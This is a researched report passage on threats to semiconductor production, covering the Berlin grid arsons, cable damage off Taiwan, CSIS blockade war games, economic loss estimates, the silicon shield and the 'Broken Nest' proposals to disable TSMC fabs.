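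## Arson, cut cables and other deniable sabotage in Europe and near Taiwan

A fab depends on power lines and data cables that run far beyond its fence, where staff checks and network security don't protect them from sabotage. In September 2025 arsonists cut the power to a Berlin technology park for two and a half days. Earlier that year a ship with a Chinese crew had broken an undersea cable off Taiwan. Neither incident seems to have affected chip production. But acts like these are cheap and hard to trace to a government, so a state could use them against the chip industry without going to war. Officials often call them "grey-zone" operations, meaning hostile acts not serious enough to justify a military response.

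### The Berlin power cut of September 2025

On 9 September 2025 a fire destroyed high-voltage cables in south-east Berlin. About 50,000 customers lost power at 5:09 a.m., according to *on the power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal* (2025), an update from the city's grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin. The operator reconnected 14,000 by late afternoon, but the last customers waited about 60 hours for a temporary repair. It was Berlin's longest power cut since the Second World War, according to the German news agency dpa's *Power supply restored in Treptow-Köpenick* (2025).

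Ahram Online's *Power outage hits Berlin, police suspect arson* reported that an unnamed anarchist group claimed responsibility online for the fire. The group's letter described it as an attack on the Adlershof technology park, the largest in Germany. Rhein-Zeitung's *Vier Verdächtige nach Anschlag auf Berliner Strommasten* lists the fields the letter named: IT, robotics, biotechnology, nanotechnology, space, security and arms. The list does not include chipmaking. About 50,000 households and 2,000 businesses lost power, so the outage affected far more people outside the park than in it.

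Businesses lost an estimated €30–70 million, according to Rhein-Zeitung. That averages €15,000–35,000 per affected business, although a few large firms probably bore much of the cost. Samsung lost several times the total at a single chip plant when Austin's power failed in 2021.

Two research institutes in Adlershof lost power completely, according to their parent organisation, Forschungsverbund Berlin (2025). One of them studies crystal growth, which is relevant to chip materials, but it does not supply fabs. All the organisation's buildings had power again by the morning of 12 September, and staff spent that day restarting the computers.

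There appear to be no public reports of the power cut affecting a chip supplier. This is weak evidence that none was affected, because companies in Berlin do not have to report lost production. When a member of the city's parliament asked how many firms had halted production in a later power cut, the government said it kept no such statistics (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin). WISTA, the park's operator, said in *Despite the 2025 arson attack* (2026) that Adlershof was still growing six months after the fire, but it has tenants to attract and would be unlikely to emphasise lasting damage.

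### The search for the arsonists

In March 2026, 500 police officers searched 17 homes and other premises in Berlin and three other places. They seized phones and laptops from two men and two women aged 28 to 36, whom prosecutors suspect of "anti-constitutional sabotage", a crime under German law. The police did not arrest them, because an arrest warrant requires stronger evidence than a search does.

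The four suspects have challenged the seizure of their devices. A year after the fire, no court had ruled on the challenge, according to dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof*. In late September the suspects were still free, and the head of Berlin's police union complained that the court and prosecutors kept passing responsibility to each other (dts Nachrichtenagentur, *GdP will Fußfesseln für linksextreme Saboteure*, 2026).

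It is also unclear whether the suspects belong to a larger network. The Warsaw research institute OSW lists the Adlershof fire among attacks attributed to the Vulkangruppe, a loose collection of far-left cells active around Berlin since 2011. But dpa reported after the March searches that there was no known link between the suspects and that group.

The Vulkangruppe did claim another arson attack, which cut power to 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in south-west Berlin on 3 January 2026. More than half were still without power on the fourth day, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nach Angriff auf Stromnetz*. In a letter that the authorities considered authentic, the group said its target was the fossil-fuel industry and that it had not aimed to cause power cuts. The January attack did more damage than the one in September, but its stated aim had nothing to do with technology companies.

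A smaller fire on 5 October 2026 shows how quickly the presumed motive can change. Police at first saw no sign of a political motive, according to dpa-AFX's *Brandanschlag auf Stromleitungen* (2026). Ten days later prosecutors had a letter in which a previously unknown group, "Kinder des Zorns" (Children of Wrath), said it had deliberately cut the power to several technology companies, some of which make products with military uses. The fire had left 19 businesses on emergency power (dpa-AFX's *Bekennerschreiben nach Brandanschlag auf Stromleitung* (2026)). The police unit for political crimes took over the case, though a letter alone does not prove who set a fire or why.

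### The captain of the Hong Tai 58

The courts moved much faster in Taiwan. On 25 February 2025 the coast guard detained the Hong Tai 58, a Togo-registered cargo ship with eight Chinese nationals aboard, after a telecommunications cable between Taiwan's main island and the Penghu islands failed. On 12 June the Tainan District Court sentenced the captain, Wang Yuliang, to three years in prison. According to the BBC's *Taiwan jails China captain for undersea cable sabotage in landmark case*, this was the first such sentence since reports of severed cables around Taiwan began in recent years.

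The court found that Wang had let the ship "wander" and that its anchor had broken the cable (Free Malaysia Today, *Taiwan jails Chinese ship captain for damaging undersea cables*, 2025). It also found that he was "willfully anchoring in a prohibited zone" (The Maritime Executive, *Taiwan Jails Chinese Master for Causing Damage to Subsea Cable*, 2025). Wang denied meaning to damage the cable. A court later ordered him to pay $560,000 for the damage (The Maritime Executive, *Taiwan orders jailed Chinese captain to pay $560,000 for damages to cable*).

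Reports differ on the captain's state of mind. Central News Agency's *Chinese ship captain handed 3-year sentence over severed telecoms cable* (2025) says he damaged the cable intentionally, while TVBS says he did so recklessly. Both may be describing the same finding, since Taiwan's criminal code treats harm as intentional if a person foresaw and accepted it, even if they did not set out to cause it.

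The court established what the ship did and convicted its captain, Wang, but it does not appear to have found that the Chinese government ordered the damage. The judges did not need to settle that question to convict him, so the lack of a finding is not evidence that he acted alone. Taiwanese officials believed that Chinese interests controlled the ship, but a Chinese owner may have no connection to the state. Evidence of an order would probably have had to come from Wang, the ship's messages or its owner's records, and the owner was outside Taiwan's reach.

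The incident posed no obvious threat to chipmaking, because TSMC has no fabs in Penghu.

### From a culprit to a government

To attribute an attack to a state, investigators must identify the culprit, then find out who gave the instructions and whether that person worked for a government. The evidence for the later steps is usually weaker. An arsonist leaves traces at the scene, but a recruiter may be abroad, use a false name and pay through an intermediary. After more than a year, the Adlershof investigators were still trying to prove who set the fire, and dpa's reports on the case mention no foreign government.

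International law makes the last step particularly hard. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private person's act counts as a state's own if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that paying, training and arming the Contra rebels did not by itself make the United States responsible for abuses the rebels committed. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A government that encourages sympathetic extremists and lets them choose the target could therefore escape legal responsibility for their attack, though it might still break other rules by supporting them.

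Governments often act on less proof than a court would need. They can expel diplomats or impose sanctions when their intelligence services are fairly confident. But they may be unwilling to publish the evidence, so other governments have to take their word for it.

### How much sabotage Russia has carried out

*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC, has the best recent count for Europe. It lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, or about three a month. Poland had 31, more than any other country, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland is primary focus of Russian sabotage, finds international report* (2026).

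ICCT lists an incident as a Russian operation only if a completed investigation or the available evidence lets it "confidently" blame Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia linked to 151 hybrid warfare operations in Europe since 2022* (2026). This rule makes the list more reliable than one that includes suspicions, but it leaves out successful sabotage that nobody has solved. ICCT adds many incidents long after they happen. Because the list includes planned operations as well as completed ones, the total is a poor measure of the damage Russia has done.

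German security agencies, using a looser definition, recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, more than twice as many as ICCT lists for all of Europe over four years. The German figure is not limited to Russian sabotage, however. It could reasonably include the Adlershof fire, which would not belong on ICCT's list. The Associated Press uses a definition between these two and counts 145 incidents that Western officials link to a Russian campaign, according to Daily Sabah.

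The trend is harder to establish. Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, according to International Institute for Strategic Studies research reported by bne IntelliNews (2026). S&P Global (2025) saw a decline in 2025 but expected it to be temporary. Part of any recent decline may reflect unfinished investigations, because researchers cannot attribute an incident to Russia until they have the evidence.

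### Why a state might hire saboteurs

Russia recruits "disposable agents" mainly with money rather than ideology, according to Euractiv's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. These recruits cost little, and when the police catch one, Russia does not lose a trained officer. According to the commentary, the attacks are often small but together raise the cost of supporting Ukraine.

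Deniability also weakens the case for retaliation. A country that wants its allies to join a response has to convince them that a particular government was responsible, and each ally may have its own reasons to doubt it. After attacks on a Polish railway line in November 2025, Poland blamed Russian intelligence and sent 10,000 troops to guard critical infrastructure, but it did not attack Russia. Poland would have found it much harder to respond only with guards if Russia had openly fired a missile at the railway.

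A state that uses proxies to keep sabotage deniable gives up control. A recruit hired for a few hundred euros may do the job badly, choose an easier target or tell the police everything. Ideological agents may work for free, but they have their own aims. If a foreign government had wanted to stop one company in Adlershof, it would have gained little from an attack that mostly cut off households and prompted a search by 500 police officers.

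A state can also do only so much damage and still expect to deny it. Few governments would go to war over a burnt warehouse. But if a fire stopped a large part of TSMC's production for months, several countries would investigate thoroughly, and China would be the first suspect whatever they found. Its opponents might respond without conclusive proof. Deniable sabotage therefore suits a state that wants to harass the chip industry better than one that wants to shut it down, unless war is imminent and the state needs only a few days of confusion.

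### Whether such acts could stop a fab for weeks

None of the incidents above is known to have stopped chip production. The closest parallel is a March 2024 arson attack on the grid that cut power to Tesla's car factory near Berlin and stopped production for about a week. OSW also lists this attack under the Vulkangruppe.

A sudden power cut like the one in Adlershof could plausibly stop a fab for weeks, even if the attackers never reached the plant. Samsung's Austin plant stayed shut for about four weeks after a planned cut of similar length. The effect would depend largely on whether the fab had another source of power and how many wafers and tools the cut damaged.

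The absence of known cases is thus only modestly reassuring. It may mean that fabs have well-protected supplies, or that few saboteurs have tried.

### What governments and grid operators have done

Berlin's grid operator plans to invest about €3 billion in its network by 2029, according to a city government reply published by the city's parliament. The money is for expansion and modernisation as well as resilience, and the city had already put €300 million of new capital into the publicly owned energy business in 2024, so the plan is not simply a response to the arson. In the same reply, the city government told companies that they were responsible for protecting themselves against power cuts, for instance with their own generators. This is practical for an office or laboratory, but a leading-edge fab uses so much electricity that generators can usually keep only its essential systems running.

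Research institutes in Adlershof asked the city for better protection of its supply networks in a joint statement published by IGAFA (2025). German federal prosecutors took over the January investigation on suspicion that the attackers belonged to a terrorist organisation. In September 2026 they also took over the case of a 48-year-old man in custody who had claimed responsibility for several attacks on the power grid, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesanwaltschaft übernimmt Ermittlungen zu Strom-Sabotage* (2026).

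The *White Paper on Russian acts of sabotage and subversion* from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) calls on the countries around the Baltic Sea to go further by taking both defensive and retaliatory measures. It argues that only a consistent regional response will deter Russia. When each country responds on its own, a saboteur can move on to whichever one reacts least.

The law limits what governments can do at sea before a cable breaks. By May 2026 the European Union had sanctioned 632 ships in Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers it uses to evade oil sanctions, according to ACLED's *Russia's shadow fleet presents sustained hybrid war threat*. Sanctions can keep these ships out of European ports but do not automatically let a coastal state board them. To board a ship in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast, a European state needs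 either reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is flying a false flag or a criminal investigation that justifies the interception.

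## A Chinese blockade or bombardment of Taiwan

China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it would claim a legal right to stop any ship bound for the island. Its coast guard could delay ships with inspections, its navy could close the ports, or its missiles could hit the island. Any of these could stop TSMC's fabs without targeting them, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and many of the materials and machines the fabs use.

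### How a fab could stop without a direct hit

In a quarantine, China would stop or inspect selected ships, probably with its coast guard, and call it law enforcement. In a blockade, it would close Taiwan's ports, and perhaps its airspace, to all traffic it had not approved. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explains in *Report Launch* (2025), a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine is not. The difference may matter less to shipping companies, which could stay away in either case. A bombardment would hit targets on Taiwan itself, perhaps to prepare for an invasion.

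Fabs need a great deal of electricity but little cargo by weight. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), a CSIS study of a blockade, therefore assumes that a shipping shortage alone would not stop chip production. Fabs could continue if they had priority for electricity and water, if planes could carry the finished chips out, and if civilian or military aircraft could bring in hazardous chemicals and gases. If China also closed the airspace, only the first of these conditions could still be met. Helium would be a particular problem because it can't be stored for long in its containers.

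Spare parts and specialists might take longer to run short. Equipment makers keep engineers near large customers to service the most complex machines, but foreign governments would probably tell their citizens to leave Taiwan as a crisis grew, perhaps before China stopped any ships. Bloomberg Economics (2026) points out that local engineers may also be reluctant to work during a siege. There seems to be no public estimate of how long a leading-edge fab could run without visiting engineers or new parts.

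A bombardment could stop the fabs within hours. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its economic centres, so Bloomberg Economics thinks damage to fabs may be unavoidable even if China aims carefully. Nearby explosions could also disturb the fabs' tools, much as earthquakes have done. Cyberattacks could cut off the fabs' power or water. A sudden power failure would probably do more harm than rationing, because TSMC would have no time to finish wafers or shut down its tools in an orderly way.

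### Eleven days of gas

Taiwan imported over 94% of its energy in 2024, according to official Taiwanese statistics cited in the US Energy Information Administration's *Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026). Other recent estimates are 96% and 98%. Natural gas produced 43% of the island's electricity in 2024 and coal about 40%. Taiwan closed its last nuclear power plant in May 2025, and gas now provides nearly half of its electricity.

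Gas is also the fuel Taiwan can store least of. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Chen Chung-hsien, a deputy head of the Energy Administration, said in April 2026 that Taiwan had about 11 days of LNG onshore and planned to raise this to 14 days from 2027. Taiwan News reported that the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that spring that actual stocks had stayed above 12 days. The figures are compatible if 11 days is the legal minimum. In 2024, S&P Global reported official figures of about 39 days for coal stocks and 146 for oil. But oil produces only about 1% of Taiwan's electricity, so the oil reserve does little to keep fabs running.

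The formula for days of cover applies here too. An 11-day stock lasts 11 days if all deliveries stop and 22 days if a quarantine stops half of them. The planned increase would add three days in the first case and six in the second, which would help but is far too little to outlast a months-long blockade.

The Iran war tested part of this system. Qatar had supplied about a third of Taiwan's LNG, and none of its cargoes arrived in April or May 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Without replacements, an 11-day stock would have run out in about 33 days. But American deliveries rose from 0.44 million tonnes in March–May 2025 to 1.33 million in the same months of 2026. This increase was about half of what Qatar had delivered between January and March. By early May Taiwan had secured enough gas to last through September and reported no electricity shortages, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates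 It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). This is good evidence that Taiwan can replace a lost supplier, but its ports were open throughout, and a blockade would stop the American tankers as well.

### Twenty-six games of a blockade

For *Lights Out?*, CSIS ran 26 war games set in 2028. In 21 games, the project's staff fixed how far each side would escalate, then played 20 one-week turns. China's actions ranged from only boarding merchant ships to attacking Taiwan, American forces and sometimes Japan. In the other five games, outside experts chose how far to escalate and played for three to five weeks. The staff used a model to work out which ships arrived, how much electricity Taiwan could produce from their fuel, and which industries would get it.

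They also calculated what would happen if no ships got through at all:

| Week of a total blockade | Fuel that has run out | Electricity, compared with normal | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Near normal | Normal |
| 3 | Gas | 73% | Normal, while most other manufacturing halves |
| 9 | Gas and coal | 24% | Virtually none |
| 21 | Gas, coal and oil | 17% | None |

Chip production lasts into the ninth week only because the model assumes it gets some protection from power cuts. When Taiwan's electricity supply falls to 40% of normal, chip and electronics makers still get 56% of their usual supply. When it falls to 20%, they get 8%. A fab can't run all its tools at half power, so TSMC would probably have to shut some fabs to keep others working. If the government protected homes and shops more than the model assumes, chip production could stop weeks earlier.

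The figures are also slightly out of date because the model includes a nuclear plant that Taiwan closed as the study was being finished. Cancian estimates that the closure removes 6% of generating capacity. Subtracting six percentage points would leave about 67% of normal electricity in week 3 and 18% in week 9. Taiwan's energy policy is moving toward no nuclear power, less coal and more gas. In a version with that mix, electricity met only 18% of needs by week 8, compared with 75% in the other versions. Compulsory rationing and two more weeks of fuel delayed the decline by about three weeks.

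A total blockade is an extreme case, and some supplies reached Taiwan in every war game actually played. In one, China attacked ships offshore while American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys from Japan. Electricity fell to 35% of normal before the convoys restored it, and more than 100 merchant ships were lost, according to CSIS. Taiwan did much worse without American intervention, when Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading for the island.

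Taiwan's electricity production was lowest when China was willing to escalate further than its opponents or when it attacked the grid. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports the study's warning that production could fall to 20% of its earlier level, at which point all manufacturing would stop. Two of the five games with outside players ended in a general war. The games can't predict how long Taiwan would hold out, and Cancian leaves that judgement to the reader.

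In the summer of 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, and a research centre in Taipei ran a smaller exercise on a quarantine. Five teams played three scenarios in which China interfered with Taiwan's energy imports. According to FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan’s Energy Lifelines* (2025), reducing LNG deliveries to a trickle would halve the capacity of Taiwan's grid, and the government would eventually have to choose whether to power homes and hospitals or chipmakers.

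FDD's estimate is almost twice the 27% fall in the CSIS model when gas runs out, partly because the CSIS model lets Taiwan divert coal from industry to power stations. FDD's figure is close to the share of electricity from gas, which suggests that it allows for little substitution. In the exercise, China also quietly pressed Qatar to delay its LNG shipments. Taiwan's experience in 2026 suggests that it could cope with that delay alone, but not with interference at its ports.

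Customers abroad, such as Nvidia, cannot use chips that are stuck in Taiwan, so the date when flights out stop may matter more to them than the date when the fabs run out of power. Bloomberg Economics expects stocks of chips elsewhere to run out within weeks of a full blockade. If the fabs had stood idle, restarting exports could take months after the blockade ended.

### The cost of a crisis and the part due to chips

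Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global GDP. It puts the cost of a year-long blockade at 5.3%. It considers both unlikely for now. It chose a year-long blockade to make its scenarios easier to compare, and expects a real one to end much sooner.

In the blockade scenario, the world loses all the chips made in Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (processors rather than memory) and 31% for less advanced ones. The 62% is much lower than the usual figure of around 90%, probably because Bloomberg counts more generations of chips as advanced. Output falls by about 60% for products such as smartphones and 30% for those that use older chips, such as cars. The United States and China also impose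 50% tariffs on each other, and financial markets suffer a moderate shock.

In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own older chips, trade between China and the United States ends, fighting disrupts ports across East Asia, and the financial shock is larger. Bloomberg Economics assumes that Taiwan's economy shrinks by 40%, based on other modern wars.

Bloomberg Economics gives no exact figure for the share of either loss that comes from chips, but its assumptions allow a rough calculation. Industries that use chips directly account for 5.3% of world output, coincidentally the same percentage as the estimated loss from a blockade. If their output fell by 30–60%, the direct loss would be 1.6–3.2% of world output, or about 30–60% of the total loss from a blockade. Chip shortages would also cause some of the remaining loss, for instance when car factories bought less steel. This fits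 Bloomberg Economics' statement that chips account for most of the damage in a blockade.

In a war, output in these industries falls by 65–75% outside China and by less inside it. The direct loss is therefore at most 4% of world output, or about two-fifths of the total loss. The full share due to chips is higher but hard to isolate, because the model counts only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock in each industry. Even if Taiwan kept supplying chips, some of the same factories would lose output because they couldn't ship their products.

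An older industry study gives much higher losses. It found that losing access to Taiwan's chips could cut American output by 11% and China's by 16%, according to Finviz, a financial website. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, commissioned the study in 2022 and kept it confidential until The New York Times reported on it in February 2026. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* carries the newspaper's account.

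If the study considered only the loss of chips, that loss accounts for the whole 11%, which is more than three times Bloomberg Economics' estimate of the American loss in a blockade and more than its estimate for a war. The study's assumptions are not public, so it's impossible to say which estimate is better. The study's figure may be higher because it assumed that factories would stop completely when they lacked a single chip. Bloomberg Economics assumes that output falls in line with the supply of chips, but says that a complete halt in all chip-using industries would raise the world's loss in a war to over 15%. The trade body was seeking government subsidies in 2022, so it had an interest in an alarming number, though that interest would have given it little reason to keep the study confidential.

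Two other estimates of a blockade's cost are lower. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a Sydney think tank, puts it at $2.7 trillion on its website Vision of Humanity. In 2022, the consultancy Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade without lethal force would cost a minimum of about $2 trillion.

| Estimate | Scenario | World GDP | China's GDP | US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | US–China war | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% |
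| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Year-long blockade | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% |
| Industry study, 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | – | −16% | −11% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | −2.8% | −7% | – |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade without lethal force | About −2% | – | – |

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a year-long blockade would shrink Taiwan's economy by 12.5%, which may be too optimistic. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates nearly 40%. In the CSIS model, almost all manufacturing stops in the ninth week of a total blockade. An economy with no manufacturing for most of a year would surely lose more than 12.5% of its output, so Bloomberg's figure makes sense only if a good deal of fuel gets through.

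The AI boom could also make the financial damage worse than any of these models estimate. TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion, and Bloomberg Economics warns that a crisis could cause a larger market crash than it has modelled. None of these figures directly measures the loss of AI computing power, which could last much longer than a fall in share prices.

### What China would lose and might gain

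China has strong economic reasons to keep Taiwan's fabs running. It turns Taiwanese chips into cars, appliances and other products worth far more than the chips, and electronics make up 23% of its exports. In every estimate that covers both countries, China loses a larger share of its GDP than the United States does. The gap is smaller in dollars, since at 2024 levels of GDP the war scenario would cost China about $2.1 trillion and the United States about $1.9 trillion.

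China could try to avoid some of this loss by exempting its own trade with Taiwan from a blockade. Trade experts who advised the CSIS project thought this plausible, and there are precedents. During the American Civil War, for example, the Union blockaded the South but let it send cotton to northern mills. If China could still buy chips while its rivals could not, it would gain a lot of leverage. But Taiwan would have to cooperate, and it would have little reason to keep supplying the country blockading it.

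The case that China could gain from a stoppage is strongest if one looks only at chips. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, China keeps its own older chips at home, so the shortage cuts output in its chip-using industries by 30%, compared with 65–75% elsewhere. Huawei's supply chain partly protects it, while Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales. American export controls already keep China from buying many of the best AI chips, so it would lose less if their production stopped. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about catching up in AI might therefore accept large losses if American companies lost more of their new computing power.

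However, a war would cut China's GDP by 11% by disrupting its trade and its access to Taiwan's chips. China's relative gain in chips would also be hard to predict, because the United States would keep the AI chips it had already installed and TSMC's Arizona fabs might still produce some wafers. Such a gain could make China less reluctant to go to war for other reasons, but it seems a poor reason to start one.

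Capturing the plants would be more attractive to China than stopping them, if it could make them work. It would need TSMC's engineers to cooperate, and it would need parts, software and chemicals from Japan, Europe and the United States, whose governments could block the exports. Bloomberg Economics notes that Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan even after a peaceful unification. It almost certainly would after an invasion. Taiwan or its allies might also disable the fabs before Chinese forces reached them. China could still learn from captured machines and documents, but it would be unlikely to take over a working TSMC.

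### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the claim that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. China might hold back because it needs the chips, or the United States might defend Taiwan because it needs them. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term around 2000, and Tsai Ing-wen used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021, when she was Taiwan's president.

American officials have given the second version some support. In January 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that losing Taiwan's chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse", according to World Trade Scanner. But a country that would suffer from a war also has a reason to avoid one, or to press Taiwan into concessions before the chips run out. Donald Trump suggested during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its own defence, so the chips evidently haven't made American help certain.

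Critics of the first version argue that chips rank low among Beijing's motives. China had claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC opened in 1987, and every Chinese leader since Mao Zedong has made unification a central goal. Bloomberg Economics thinks the most likely trigger for an invasion is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to separate permanently. A leader who believed that might invade even if it meant losing access to Taiwan's chips. This is a strong objection to the idea that chips alone could prevent a war. It's weaker against the claim that they add to the harm China would expect from one, because Chinese leaders have also put off an invasion for fear of failure and economic damage.

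The absence of a Chinese attack doesn't prove that Taiwan's chip industry acts as a shield. Swift complained at the CSIS discussion that people often credit deterrence when no attack happens, without checking whether deterrence was the reason. China may have held back because of the American navy, the difficulty of crossing the strait or its own economic troubles. The shield also seems weaker against a quarantine than against an invasion, because China could start a quarantine gradually and end it before the fabs lost power.

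Taiwan would find it awkward to use the shield openly. In the FDD exercise, the Taiwanese team warned important customers that Chinese pressure could cause chip shortages. Participants thought this might bring in the United States, but FDD notes that China could call it "economic hostage-taking" and that it could damage Taiwan's reputation as a reliable supplier. The American team responded to the crisis partly by seeking more Taiwanese investment in the United States, including chip plants, which suggests that such warnings could encourage customers to reduce their reliance on Taiwan.

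Many people in Taiwan already worry that TSMC's plants abroad weaken the shield. Opposition politicians complained about this in 2025, when TSMC announced that it would invest another $100 billion in the United States. They are right, since each fab in Arizona gives America slightly less reason to protect the ones in Taiwan. But the shield will weaken slowly, because building alternative sources of chips will take decades, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026). Even German carmakers would still have about 1 million vehicles at risk in 2030 if they lost Taiwan's supply, down from up to 1.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Intelligence estimates in the Bloomberg Economics report.

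Plants abroad would also reduce the damage if deterrence failed. Whether they make Taiwan safer therefore depends on how much the shield protects it. If China cares mostly about unification and the United States mostly about its military position in Asia, Taiwan loses little when TSMC builds elsewhere. If American support depends heavily on chips, Taiwan could lose a lot, though probably not for many years.

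## Proposals to destroy or disable Taiwan's chip plants in a war

The silicon shield depends on China hesitating to put Taiwan's chip plants at risk. Since 2021, several American strategists and politicians have proposed going further with "denial by destruction", a promise that the plants would be destroyed or disabled in an invasion so that China could not use them. No government has announced a plan to do this, and Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea.

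### The "Broken Nest" proposal

The best-known proposal comes from *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's quarterly journal. It was the college's most downloaded paper of the year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's undersecretary of defense for policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed*.

McKinney and Harris think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. This claim rests on one anonymous source, and 14 hours seems very short for an island of over 23 million people. But if China expects to win, a threat to defeat the invasion will not deter China, and a threat of all-out war between two nuclear powers is dangerous for everyone.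 McKinney and Harris would rather make victory unattractive. Their title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs could stay whole beneath a broken nest.

McKinney and Harris propose a "targeted scorched-earth strategy", which they argue would work best as a threat to destroy TSMC's facilities. If the threat were carried out, China would gain no chip industry from conquering Taiwan, and its own factories would lose their most important chip supplier in the middle of a war. Chinese plants made only 6% of the chips China used in 2020. McKinney and Harris expect the resulting economic crisis to last for years and endanger the Communist Party's legitimacy, which depends partly on growth and stability at home.

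Under McKinney and Harris's proposal, Taiwan would make the threat and carry it out. The United States would help with planning but avoid any act that China could regard as war. To make the threat believable, they suggest an "automatic mechanism" that would act once an invasion was certain, and a public statement by Taiwan's leaders that they would not let an enemy have the industry. Allied governments would prepare to evacuate TSMC's engineers.

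Their historical precedent is Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron ore mines if Nazi Germany invaded. The precedent is weak because Germany could buy Swedish ore for most of the war and so had less reason to seize it.

The threat to the fabs was one part of the proposal. McKinney and Harris also wanted Taiwan to prepare for guerrilla resistance and the United States to threaten sanctions. They suggested that Washington hint that it might let Japan, South Korea and Australia develop nuclear weapons. In return, the United States would assure China that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence. They wrote that none of the punishments would be enough alone. Later debate was mostly about blowing up TSMC, with little discussion of the reassurance to China.

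McKinney (2024) explained in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that the idea came partly from the silicon shield and partly from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels. In the novels, humanity holds off an alien invasion by threatening to reveal the location of both civilisations to the rest of the universe, which would doom them. Like humanity in the novels, Taiwan would find it hard to convince an enemy that it would ruin itself.

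### American statements and Taiwanese replies

Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, shifted the discussion from what Taiwan might do to what its allies might do. In November 2022 he said he did not think the United States would ever allow China to take the factories intact, according to Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. In March 2023 he compared destroying them to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940. France had been Britain's ally until it surrendered to Germany a few weeks earlier, and the attack killed more than 1,000 French sailors.

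Asked in Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023) whether the plants would really be gone, O'Brien replied, "I can't imagine they'd be intact", but did not say that any plan existed. According to the Taiwanese news site yam News, he has since clarified three times that only China would destroy TSMC. That claim is hard to reconcile with the comparison to the French fleet.

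Elbridge Colby, another former Trump official, wrote in May 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC intact. He also argued that the decision was too important to leave to Taiwan alone, and that Taiwan would make an invasion more likely if it seemed unwilling to destroy the company, according to Asia Business Daily. Colby was not in government at the time, but in 2025 he became the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. There is no public sign that the views in his posts have become American policy. Shih Jun-ji, a former Taiwanese vice premier, cited Colby's warning at a Taipei conference in December 2025, Focus Taiwan reported.

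Outside Trump's circle, Seth Moulton, a Democratic member of Congress, also suggested blowing up TSMC's plants to keep them out of Chinese hands, though he acknowledged that the Taiwanese were not fond of the idea. He later claimed that the video of his remarks had been edited, according to the Taiwan-based writer Brian Hioe.

Taiwanese officials gave two different replies to these proposals. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said in October 2022 that nobody needed to destroy the plants because China might capture them but could not make them produce chips. Chiu Kuo-cheng, the defence minister, said in May 2023 that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate an American attempt to destroy TSMC (3DTested's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*). Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, told the American broadcaster CBS that a war would destroy the company along with everything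 else.

### Mark Liu's case that a captured TSMC could not operate

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, gave the fullest version of Chen's argument on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022). "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said. He explained that the fabs depend on constant contact with companies in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and diagnostic software, and that an invasion would cut these links and leave the fabs unable to operate.

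David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the technology investor) writes in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that Washington could stop captured plants from operating by forbidding American companies to support them. Taiwan's economy ministry expects that a lack of supplies and unstable power would paralyse the plants soon after a war began, even without physical damage.

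McKinney thinks this argument relies too much on the present. He argues that, given enough time, Chinese engineers would probably find a good enough solution, as they have with older lithography machines. He also complains that statements like Chen's are almost an invitation to seize TSMC. Gaurav Yadav and Robert Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that other countries could keep up sanctions after an invasion, because the sanctions would hurt everyone involved.

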